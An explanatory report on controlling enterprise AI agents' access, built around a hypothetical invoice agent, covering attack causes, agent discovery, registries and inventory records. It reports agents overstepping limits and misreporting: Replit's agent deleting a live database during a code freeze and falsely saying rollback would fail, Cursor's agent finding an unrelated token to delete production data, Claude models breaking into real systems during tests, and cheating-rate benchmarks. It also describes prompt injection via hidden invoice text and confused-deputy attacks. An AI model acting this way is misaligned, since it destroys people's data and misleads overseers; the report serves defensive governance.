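Companies have few tools for the last step. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and argue that conventional access control governs only the first. For example, file permissions wouldn't have stopped the hypothetical agent that worked out salaries, because it was allowed to read every document it used. Booth and colleagues ask commenters how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and how it should decide whether a given user may see the combined answer.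 This is harder when an agent serves a whole team. South knows of no popular protocol for agents whose users share a conversation but have different permissions.

Suppose someone on the firm's IT staff set up the invoice agent from the earlier hypothetical example in an afternoon and made three decisions, each for an understandable reason.

Most invoices arrive in the accounts mailbox, but a few suppliers write directly to the buyer they know. The IT employee therefore gave the agent app-only permission to read every mailbox in the firm. This is easy to do in Microsoft Graph, where a single permission lets an application read all users' mailbox items with nobody signed in, according to Merill's *MailboxItem.Read.All*. The agent got access to about 500 mailboxes, but it would have needed only the accounts mailbox if the firm had asked suppliers to send their invoices there.

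The agent needed only to create payments, but it holds the finance system's ready-made role for accounts payable managers, which covers both creating and approving them. Many firms split these two powers between two people so that nobody can pay out money alone.

Finally, the agent logs in to the finance system with an API key. The IT employee set the key never to expire, because an expired key would have stopped supplier payments until somebody noticed.

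A reviewer might object only mildly to each grant on its own, but together they allow much more. If the agent watches all 500 mailboxes for invoices, anyone who can email any employee can send text to software that can both create and approve a payment. Before the agent had this access, a stranger's fake invoice had to get past a clerk and an approver.

The mailboxes also contain facts that nobody meant to bring together. A law firm's invoice might list employment advice for the Leeds office. In another mailbox, the facilities manager asks when that office's lease ends, and in a third, a director postpones next year's hiring there. Each message reveals little by itself, but an agent that can read all three could infer that the office is going to close, and could mention it to a clerk who asked why the law firm's bill was so high.

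Employees' mail will also include passwords that colleagues have sent one another and links for resetting other passwords. The invoice agent can't follow a reset link because none of its four tools is a browser. If someone later gives it a browser to download invoices from suppliers' websites, its effective access could extend to many of the services employees use, without any change to the three original grants.

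The agent's tools restrict only requests made through the agent's program. A person who found a copy of the finance key could call the finance system directly from another computer, bypassing the model, its instructions and its tool descriptions. That person could create and approve payments to suppliers who had sent no invoice, and the log would record the payments as the invoice agent's. The key has no expiry date, so it would work until someone deleted it.

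None of the firm's administrators would see all of this on screen. The mail administrator sees one application with a read permission, and the finance administrator sees a standard role and an active key. Unclear ownership makes anyone less likely to connect the two. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers a survey in which 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately scoped, yet a significant share didn't know how often the agents' credentials were changed.

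## How an agent with access causes damage

The hypothetical invoice agent can read 500 mailboxes and can both create and approve payments. It could cost the firm money if the model misunderstood an invoice, or if a thief copied the agent's key and used it without involving the model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can inject instructions, steal credentials and abuse tools without changing the underlying model. Buying a better model after every incident would therefore leave some causes unaddressed.

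The table separates six causes. A single incident can involve more than one.

| Cause | What sets it off | Example with the invoice agent | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistake | The agent or its user has a fact wrong | A supplier resends an invoice under a new number, and the agent pays twice | Payment limits and a way to undo |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Something blocks the task | A payment is waiting for approval, so the agent approves it | Withholding the approval permission |
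| Prompt injection | The agent reads text that an attacker wrote | Hidden text in an invoice instructs the agent to skip the purchase-order check | Fixed checks outside the model |
| Confused deputy | Someone with fewer rights makes a request | A warehouse employee who can't approve payments asks the agent to release one | Checking the requester's rights as well as the agent's |
| Stolen credential | A thief copies a key or token | The thief creates payments from another computer | Narrow, short-lived credentials |
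| Compromised tool | An attacker takes over software the agent relies on | The purchase-order tool returns fake orders that match fake invoices | Vetting tools and limiting what each can reach |

### A mistake that nobody stopped

In February 2026, the developer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes how the agent deleted a different site's live systems.

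The work involved Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file behind, so Terraform started with an empty list and began building duplicates of existing systems. Grigorev stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent loaded the old file, which listed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. It then ran the command that removes everything on the list.

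The command deleted a database holding two and a half years of coursework, along with every backup Grigorev could see. Amazon's support staff found another copy on their side and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev had to upgrade to a support plan that added about 10% to the cloud bill.

The agent was trying to do the job Grigorev had given it, and nobody had attacked it. It announced the command beforehand and said that removal through Terraform would be cleaner, which Grigorev thought sounded logical. A person watching an agent offers little protection if both are working from the same wrong assumption. The agent had also advised against running the new site and the course platform in one setup, but Grigorev did so to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev accepts the blame. The agent had permission to destroy live systems, and there was no deletion protection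 or independent backup to limit the damage.

### Agents that push past an obstacle

An agent acts recklessly when it takes a harmful step, or ignores a rule or warning, because doing so seems to advance its task. Recklessness can be hard to distinguish from a plain mistake, but the remedies differ. Better information would have prevented Grigorev's loss, but a reckless agent often already has the information it needs and goes ahead anyway.

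Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, despite a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that Lemkin had given eleven explicit instructions to leave the live system alone.

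The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, according to Fortune (2025). The rollback did restore the data, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The agent was doing development work but could write to the production database. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

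Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates a similar loss at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It had no credential for the deletion, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task.

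PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed every other operation at Railway, the company's cloud provider. A single request deleted the production database and its attached backups in nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories and emails.

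Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens could be limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the setup screens didn't make this option obvious. Neither mentions a token that could only manage domains. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion within 48 hours. The API did not, but Railway has since changed that. A post from Crane in Tom's Hardware shows that Railway had recovered the lost data by 27 April.

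Cursor's agent was subject to written rules against destructive commands. When asked why it had broken them, it produced what Crane calls a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent quoted one of the rules, which is decent evidence that they were in its instructions. The confession is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation will usually write a plausible one.

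### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. In September, it added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

In each test, a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target's machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

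Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5's actions the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying unsuccessfully to abort its task.

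Anthropic first treated these cases as something close to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later tested that explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changing the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model admitted possible harm more readily, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

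Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything, and an invoice agent's work is certainly very different from a hacking exercise. But the lack of isolation can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the model also took unauthorised actions, this time with internet access that the UK AI Security Institute had given it on purpose.

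METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a wider range of cases. METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The list can't show how common such incidents are or which company's models are worst. Almost half the entries come from Anthropic's published reports, probably more because of how much Anthropic discloses than because of how its models behave.

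### What cheating rates measure

Measuring rates requires a test in which every model faces the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes such a test for reward hacking, where an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

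Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The same could happen in a company.

But the rates count fudging a harmless score the same as deleting a colleague's file, so they don't measure damage. The scenarios also give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so a company can't tell from the benchmark how often such opportunities arise in its own work. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 invoices the invoice agent processes each month offer a shortcut. At 0.8% the agent would take one about once every six months, and at 62.8% about 13 times a month.

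Cawley (2026) argues in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that cheating on small tasks is a warning about more important ones. This seems plausible, but the Gray Swan rates alone don't establish it, since a model might behave more carefully when the consequences are obvious. A low rate in one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

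### Prompt injection

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need a login. At the invented firm, somebody could email an invoice containing an instruction that people can't see. If the model followed it, the agent's program would run the resulting tool call with the agent's credential, and the finance system would receive a valid request from the usual account.

None of the deletions at DataTalks.Club, SaaStr and PocketOS began this way, so tests are a better guide to how often such attacks succeed. The best-known early example is NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, which uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection through data that an agent reads. NIST's staff gave an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of simulated tasks and planted malicious instructions in the data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with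 81% for the strongest new attack the staff developed.

The agent was equally vulnerable in both cases, and the 11% mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were, so a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that an agent is safe. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, also reports that repeating the attacks in the same NIST research raised average success from 57% to 80%.

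Companies have moved to newer models since those numbers were collected, but the newer models are still vulnerable. In March 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. NIST found that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

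In a larger Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, as well as prompt injections, so these rates are only a rough guide to how a model handles an invoice containing a prompt injection. They also can't be compared with NIST's 81%, which was the success rate of one strong attack, because the contest counts every attempt, including weak ones.

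Even a 0.3% success rate per attempt isn't very reassuring for an agent that reads email from strangers, because sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. If attempts were independent, someone who sent 100 hostile invoices would have about a 26% chance of at least one success, or 94% at a 2.8% success rate. Real attempts are not independent, and an outsider may not be able to see why an email failed or how to improve it.

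### The confused deputy

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its high privileges gets it to use them. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but sometimes an ordinary request is enough.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a patching agent that can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs, which might have recorded an intrusion, even though the insider doesn't.

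The agencies' procurement agent, whose approval had gone out of date, is also a confused deputy, but here the attacker is an outsider rather than an insider. The attacker compromises a minor tool that cannot approve payments, but can use it to send the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own privileges.

The financial system authenticates the agent correctly and applies the right permissions, but no system checks who requested the payment or whether that person could have approved it. A more capable model might flag the request as suspicious, but it could only infer the requester's rights unless somebody gave it that information. A fixed check in the financial system would not rely on inference. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies report no losses from confused deputies.

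### Stolen credentials

The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 show how little an agent's model can matter. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, using OAuth tokens held by Drift's owner, Salesloft.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it stored code, between March and June, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruders then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker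 News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a detailed timeline. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. On 12 August an intruder used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system, then spent days studying how the data was organised. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August, when the vendors notified it.

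Some customers had pasted secrets into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. It now advises companies to watch for large exports and to give each connected application only the access it needs. A chat agent that takes visitors' questions probably doesn't need permission to export every support case.

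The chat agent's model played no part in the theft. Tokens from a calendar app would have served the thieves just as well, so the case is evidence of a problem with connected software in general, including AI agents.

### Compromised tools

For its customers, Drift was also a compromised tool. They had connected a product they trusted, and an attacker took control of it out of their sight. The breach at Vercel followed a similar path through an AI vendor. Besides stealing data, an attacker who controls a tool can feed the agent false results or instructions so that the agent carries out the attack.

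In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to a customer support agent without reviewing the component's privileges. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on old permission decisions, so the attacker can use account-management functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies add that agents choose tools partly by their descriptions and tend to pick those described persuasively, so a misleading description can lead an agent to choose a bad tool.

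One party's reckless agent can leave another party with a compromised tool. During a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, a standard public source of software, and 15 systems installed it. The operators of those systems had no connection to the test, and at least one of them lost credentials as a result.

### How much depends on access

The cases mostly support the view that the size of a loss depends more on an agent's access than on the quality of its model. The Drift thefts are the clearest example, because the stolen tokens' access limited what the intruders could take. The intruders also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but they couldn't have reached any account that a customer hadn't connected to Drift, according to Larsen and colleagues.

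Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the most capable model and had given it explicit safety rules. If the model's token could only manage domains, Railway would have refused the request even if the model had made the same guess. Likewise, Replit's agent couldn't have deleted Lemkin's records if it had been working in a development environment with no connection to them.

Cursor's agent found a domain token that nobody had given it for its task. Mythos 5 likewise obtained the vendor's credentials by itself in the break-ins, starting with an open internet connection. How hard an agent looks for access depends on the model. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

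The choice of model also greatly affects how often losses happen. In Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If that difference held for a company's own tasks, switching models could reduce the average yearly loss as much as drastically cutting permissions would, but the worst possible single loss would stay the same.

The damage also depends on whether the data can be recovered. DataTalks.Club, SaaStr and PocketOS all got their data back, in two of the three cases because a cloud provider held a copy that the customer couldn't see. With the same access and the same model, each could have lost its data permanently. These accounts come from people who wrote about serious incidents, while companies whose agents had broad access and did no harm had little reason to publish anything. The cases therefore illustrate how access turned an error into a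 large loss, but not how often this happens.

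## Finding the agents an organisation already runs

Grigorev, Lemkin and Crane each knew which agent had deleted their data, because they had set it to work themselves. In a larger organisation, the security team may not know that an agent exists. A shadow agent is one that runs in an organisation without registration or approval.

Asking staff to register their agents will find only some of them. IF4IT's *Establish and Maintain the AI Agents Inventory*, a guide from a publisher of IT management advice, recommends a deliberate search before asking anyone to fill in a form. Business teams build agents without involving engineers, vendors add agents to products that a company already licenses, and some agents create others. An employee who turned on a new feature in the sales software probably won't report it in a survey about AI agents, because they don't know it is one. Others may keep quiet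 because they expect to lose a tool they like. Asking is still worthwhile, since staff often know about agents that no scan would find.

### Where agents leave traces

The easiest place to start is the platforms on which staff build agents, since many keep their own lists. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, Microsoft's Defender security software detects every custom agent a customer has built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents, which can import lists from Amazon's and Google's clouds. Pozin and Baroudi (2026) note in *What's New in Agent 365* that some entries contain only a few of the usual fields. A platform's list misses any agent built elsewhere. It can also overcount, because it may include a prototype that somebody tested once alongside an agent that deals with customers every day.

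A company's login service, or identity provider, records which outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts through OAuth, and which scopes they agreed to. A security team might have spotted the tool behind the Vercel breach in these records. But an agent that uses an employee's password or browser session looks like the employee in them, and one that uses an API key may not appear at all. The records also include many applications that don't use AI, and a grant can remain long after the employee stops using the tool. If 40 employees connect the same note-taking agent, a count of grants may show 40 agents.

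Agents with their own credentials leave traces in lists of service accounts and in the secure stores where IT staff keep keys. IF4IT considers identity records among the most reliable ways to find undeclared agents. It suggests investigating any identity that acts continuously, at machine speed or with unusually broad permissions. A backup script could fit all three, so this search will turn up a lot of ordinary software. It will miss keys that people saved elsewhere, such as the Railway token that Cursor's agent found in an unrelated file. It may also count several agents as one if they share a key.

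Microsoft (2026) reports that people are installing agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on their own devices, often without company oversight. Security software on laptops and servers can recognise these programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender for Endpoint searches Windows devices for a fixed list of products, so it misses agents on Macs and unlisted products. The list includes the desktop apps for ChatGPT and Poe, which some employees may use only to chat. The search also requires a particular licence and works only on devices the company has enrolled, which would usually exclude a contractor's own laptop. Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, reported in June that the feature was still in preview.

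Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. A developer who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop therefore has one agent in the count, even if the work in each folder is quite different, but running it on a second laptop adds another.

Many AI applications list the MCP servers they may connect to in a configuration file, which roughly indicates what an agent can reach. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* describes a program that reads these files on developers' computers on a schedule. The program also collects the email address of each AI subscription, which distinguishes company accounts from personal ones. The files can themselves be a security problem. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets, such as keys, in public MCP configuration files in 2025.

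GitGuardian's program reads only the files of agents it supports, and a connector added to a web-based assistant may leave no file on the computer. The files can also list servers that nobody uses, although the program can check for this by rebuilding past tool calls from agents' transcripts. An entry also does not prove that an employee chose the server. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company CrowdStrike in which Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository. The plugin registered a local MCP server, which then tried to steal credentials.

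Network logs show which computers connect to AI companies' servers. An API gateway, a checkpoint for requests to a company's systems or AI models, can show which program made each request. Microsoft (2025) describes separate categories for AI model providers and MCP servers in Defender's catalogue of cloud applications, which helps sort the traffic. But a chat session and an agent may contact the same address, and an agent that runs on its vendor's servers may never connect to the company's network.

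Security software can open some encrypted traffic to see what a program is doing. Appel's *Configure AI agent runtime protection (Preview) with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* says Microsoft's version doesn't support agents that use HTTP/3 (a newer web protocol) or certificate pinning. Pinning makes a program accept only a particular server certificate, which blocks inspection software. Logs can also link activity to the wrong agent. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Discovery Limitations* says Amazon's logs of model calls don't record an agent's version, so one version's activity can appear under others.

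Invoices, card statements and expense claims can reveal a subscription that technical scans miss, such as an agent a marketing team uses only through a vendor's website. They won't reveal free tools, open-source software or features a vendor adds to an existing contract. They also don't show whether anyone uses the product, and the supplier's name on a card statement rarely indicates whether the purchase was an agent or a chat tool.

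### The report of 18,000 agents

CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian, its software for finding and controlling AI agents, in September 2026. In the keynote, its president Michael Sentonas described a Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 agents. When the customer turned on agent discovery in August, it found 18,000 on its endpoints (laptops and other devices that run CrowdStrike's security software). According to Columbus, all 18,000 showed up on the first day, so the figure does not measure growth.

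The agents included Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro, which are coding tools that many developers in one company might install. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI. Some may have been extra copies of products that the customer had already approved.

The two numbers may also count different things. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent" but doesn't define what counts as one agent in its launch announcement. If it counts agents the way Microsoft does, 6,000 developers with three coding tools each would have 18,000 agents, and a list of approved products could cover them all with three entries. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in March that its software had detected over 1,800 distinct AI applications and nearly 160 million instances of them across its customers, an average of about 89,000 instances per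 application. A total can therefore differ greatly depending on whether it counts applications or instances.

The count of 18,000 could also be too low. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian AIDR* lists discovery across cloud workloads and managed AI platforms as "coming soon", so the count probably leaves out agents that run there.

CrowdStrike also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it didn't identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, which is very small for the Fortune 500. Either the two figures use different definitions or this customer has far fewer agents per employee than CrowdStrike considers normal.

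Columbus doesn't name the customer, so outsiders can't check CrowdStrike's count of 18,000 agents. The GSA inspector general's count of bots is easier to check because it concerns a named agency at a stated date, but it covers older software and can't confirm or refute CrowdStrike's number. CrowdStrike's count is reasonable evidence that approval lists can fall far behind what staff install, but it doesn't show that 17,700 agents broke the customer's rules.

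### Reconciling the finds with the registry

An agent registry is a technical directory of agent identities that access systems can check before letting an agent in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare this registry periodically with the live set of agents and resolve any differences.

Suppose the invented firm has ten agents in its registry. It searches five of the channels and gets 30 finds: 6 from platform lists, 7 OAuth grants, 5 keys and service accounts, 9 laptops and 3 purchases. It could work through them like this:

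1. Decide what counts as one agent. The firm counts deployments, so the same product with the same permissions in the same team is one agent.
2. Remove finds that aren't agents. Two OAuth grants belong to calendar and e-signature software, two service accounts run fixed scripts, and one purchase is a chat-only subscription. That leaves 25.
3. Merge duplicates. All nine laptops run the development team's coding agent with the same permissions, so they become one find, leaving 17. The invoice agent appears three times and four other agents appear twice, so merging those leaves 11.
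4. Match each agent to an owner, starting with whoever created the account or approved the purchase. One key's creator has left the firm, so the head of the team whose system the key opens takes responsibility for now.
5. Compare the 11 live agents with the ten in the registry.
6. Investigate the mismatches before deleting or disabling anything.

| Result | First comparison | After investigation | What the firm does next |
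|---|---|---|---|
| Registered and running | 7 | 9 | Asks the owner to confirm the entry |
| Running but unregistered | 4 | 3 | Reviews the agent, then registers it or shuts it down |
| Registered but gone | 3 | 1 | Withdraws any remaining access and closes the entry |

The numbers change because two of the three agents thought to be gone still exist. One had been renamed, so it was counted as both missing and unregistered. The second runs on a Mac, which the laptop search didn't cover. Including it brings the number of live agents to 12. The third has stopped, but its API key still works. IF4IT treats leftover credentials as separate discoveries and recommends tracing them back to the agents that used them.

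The invoice agent is one of the three unregistered agents. It appeared as an entry on the agent-building platform, a mail application and a finance key. Merging these three records lets the firm see all of the agent's access in one place for the first time.

Software can do part of this work. Ping Identity's *Agent Governance*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes importing agents from several agent-building platforms and matching them to existing records. Its example rule compares one identifier, which prevents a duplicate record when the software imports the same agent again but wouldn't connect the invoice agent's platform entry to a finance key with a different name. The product doesn't yet support desktop agents or shadow agents, so the firm would still have to look for those another way.

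IF4IT advises bringing shadow agents into the inventory rather than simply disabling them, because staff who lose a useful agent often rebuild it somewhere less visible. This is sensible for an agent that sorts meeting notes, but the firm should at least remove the invoice agent's power to approve payments during the review. IF4IT also recommends repeating the search on a schedule and after events that tend to create agents, such as a vendor's new release or an acquisition.

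### Refusing agents that aren't in the registry

The six agencies also advise organisations to deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the registry. Under this rule, the login service or gateway looks up an agent's identity before it issues a token or passes on a request, and blocks the agent if it isn't registered. Otherwise, an unregistered agent would work just as well as a registered one, and its builder would have little reason to register it.

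IF4IT calls this a registration gate and wants companies to enforce it when an agent gains access, for example when an administrator issues a credential or approves a connection. Microsoft (2025) describes a related control, in which administrators quarantine an unsanctioned agent so it can't connect to company resources or other agents.

A registry can keep agents out only if someone decides what goes into it. In one of CrowdStrike's demonstrations, Columbus reports, the software found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with an identity service without human involvement. Ping Identity similarly recommends automatically creating an identity when its software finds an agent without one on a connected platform. Automatic entries are useful for discovery, but they should start as "found", and access systems should accept only those a person has marked "approved". Otherwise the discovery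 software would let in the agents the rule was meant to stop.

Errors in the registry do more harm once access depends on it. At the invented firm, the renamed agent could have lost access even though somebody had approved it. It would be safer to spend a few weeks logging the requests the rule would have blocked, then fix the mistakes before starting to refuse requests.

The rule also works only in systems that check the registry. If the finance system accepts any valid API key without that check, the invoice agent can keep paying suppliers until someone deletes its key. The six agencies also note that some agents can create sub-agents. If a sub-agent uses its parent's credential, the access system cannot distinguish it from the registered parent.

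Agents that use a person's login are harder to stop. With delegated OAuth access, the login service usually receives an identifier for the application as well as the user, so it can refuse the application. But if the agent uses the person's password or logged-in browser, it has no identity of its own to look up, and the account it uses is authorised.

Software on the clerk's laptop may be able to block the agent. CrowdStrike (2026) says Falcon Guardian lets a company choose which supported types of agent may run on managed endpoints. Because this control works by type, a firm that allows Claude Code for its developers may struggle to block an unregistered copy on the same machines. The control also has no effect on computers the firm doesn't manage. Unless the finance system rejects logins from personal devices, the clerk can log in from home and hand the session to an agent.

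## What an agent's inventory record should contain

Once the hypothetical firm has combined the invoice agent's three traces into one finding, someone has to write the inventory entry. The firm could copy the form from an existing AI inventory, such as the US government's, which is public and has thousands of entries, but the government designed that inventory for a different purpose.

### The US federal inventory

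Federal agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must list their AI every year. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* appears to be the latest version. Each inventory entry covers one "use case", a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency carry out its mission, make decisions or benefit the public.

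Agencies may report 20 common uses collectively. Some of these, such as summarising a long report, need only a chat-style tool. But the list also includes generating code, booking travel accommodation, managing social media posts and implementing security controls. Software that does these jobs may well hold credentials and change things. "Generating code" could cover both a program that suggests the next line and an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

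A collective entry is very short. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), from the US International Trade Commission, lists a yes or no for each use, the product's name and a rough number of licences or users. The entry for sorting incoming email lists yes, M365 Copilot and 1–100. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a small agency that reviews workplace safety cases, has the same columns plus examples of commercial products. Neither inventory has a column for whether the product can send or delete email.

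Agencies must report a high-impact use individually, even if it is on the common list. The threshold for high impact is whether AI serves as a "principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That test concerns the AI's part in a decision, so it could easily miss an agent whose main risk is that it can delete things.

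The longer form for individual entries includes the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor, the training data and any personal information. No field covers credentials, permissions or tools. The closest is a question about whether the use has an authorisation to operate, an official's formal decision to let an information system run. The answer could lead a reviewer to useful security documents, but one authorisation may cover a whole platform, so a "yes" reveals little about what a particular agent on it can do.

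The "AI Classification" field might separate agents from other AI. OMB's guidance describes it only as multiple choice and doesn't list the options, although FedScoop reported that a separate document explaining the fields accompanied a June 2025 version of the guidance. The published tallies don't show how many entries are agents either. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 102 uses that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot, but the Copilot name doesn't indicate whether the software is an agent.

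The federal inventory exists mainly to tell OMB and the public what agencies use AI for, so these gaps aren't really a fault. A public list of every agent's credentials and permissions would also help attackers. But a company that copied the form would learn little about its agents' access.

One lesson from the federal experience is that a form should record facts before judgements. An administrator can look up whether an agent can approve a payment, but people can argue about whether it is "high-impact". Agencies initially presumed that 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were high-impact, then ruled that they were not. At the Small Business Administration, officials and the inspector general disagreed about a pilot that flags possibly fraudulent loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory.

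People also leave fields blank. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. One required question is whether the use has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent recount of OMB's data, found that 37 of the 445 high-impact entries reported an established fail-safe and 317 gave no answer. The question doesn't apply to uses that aren't in full use yet, which may include some of those 317, so Brookings' figure is the better measure of missing answers.

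Some agencies also left out permanent identifiers. To compare 2024 with 2025, Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which works only if the names stay the same. A renamed agent had already confused the invented firm's count.

### The fields, and the invoice agent's entry

IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* offers a good test for an agent's record, which is whether readers can use it to answer "What can this agent do, under whose authority, against which systems", and with which data and controls. IF4IT's minimum list has 31 fields, including the agent's jurisdictions, vendor dependencies and incident history. A multinational bank may need them all, but a firm of 500 people would probably keep only half of them up to date, so the record below is shorter. It describes the invoice agent as the firm found it, before anyone reduced its access.

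| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the invented invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and status | Which agent is this, and may it run? | AG-011; found, not approved |
| Owner | Who answers for it? | Head of accounts payable; technical contact is the IT employee who built it |
| Purpose | What is it for? | Pay supplier invoices that match an order and query the rest |
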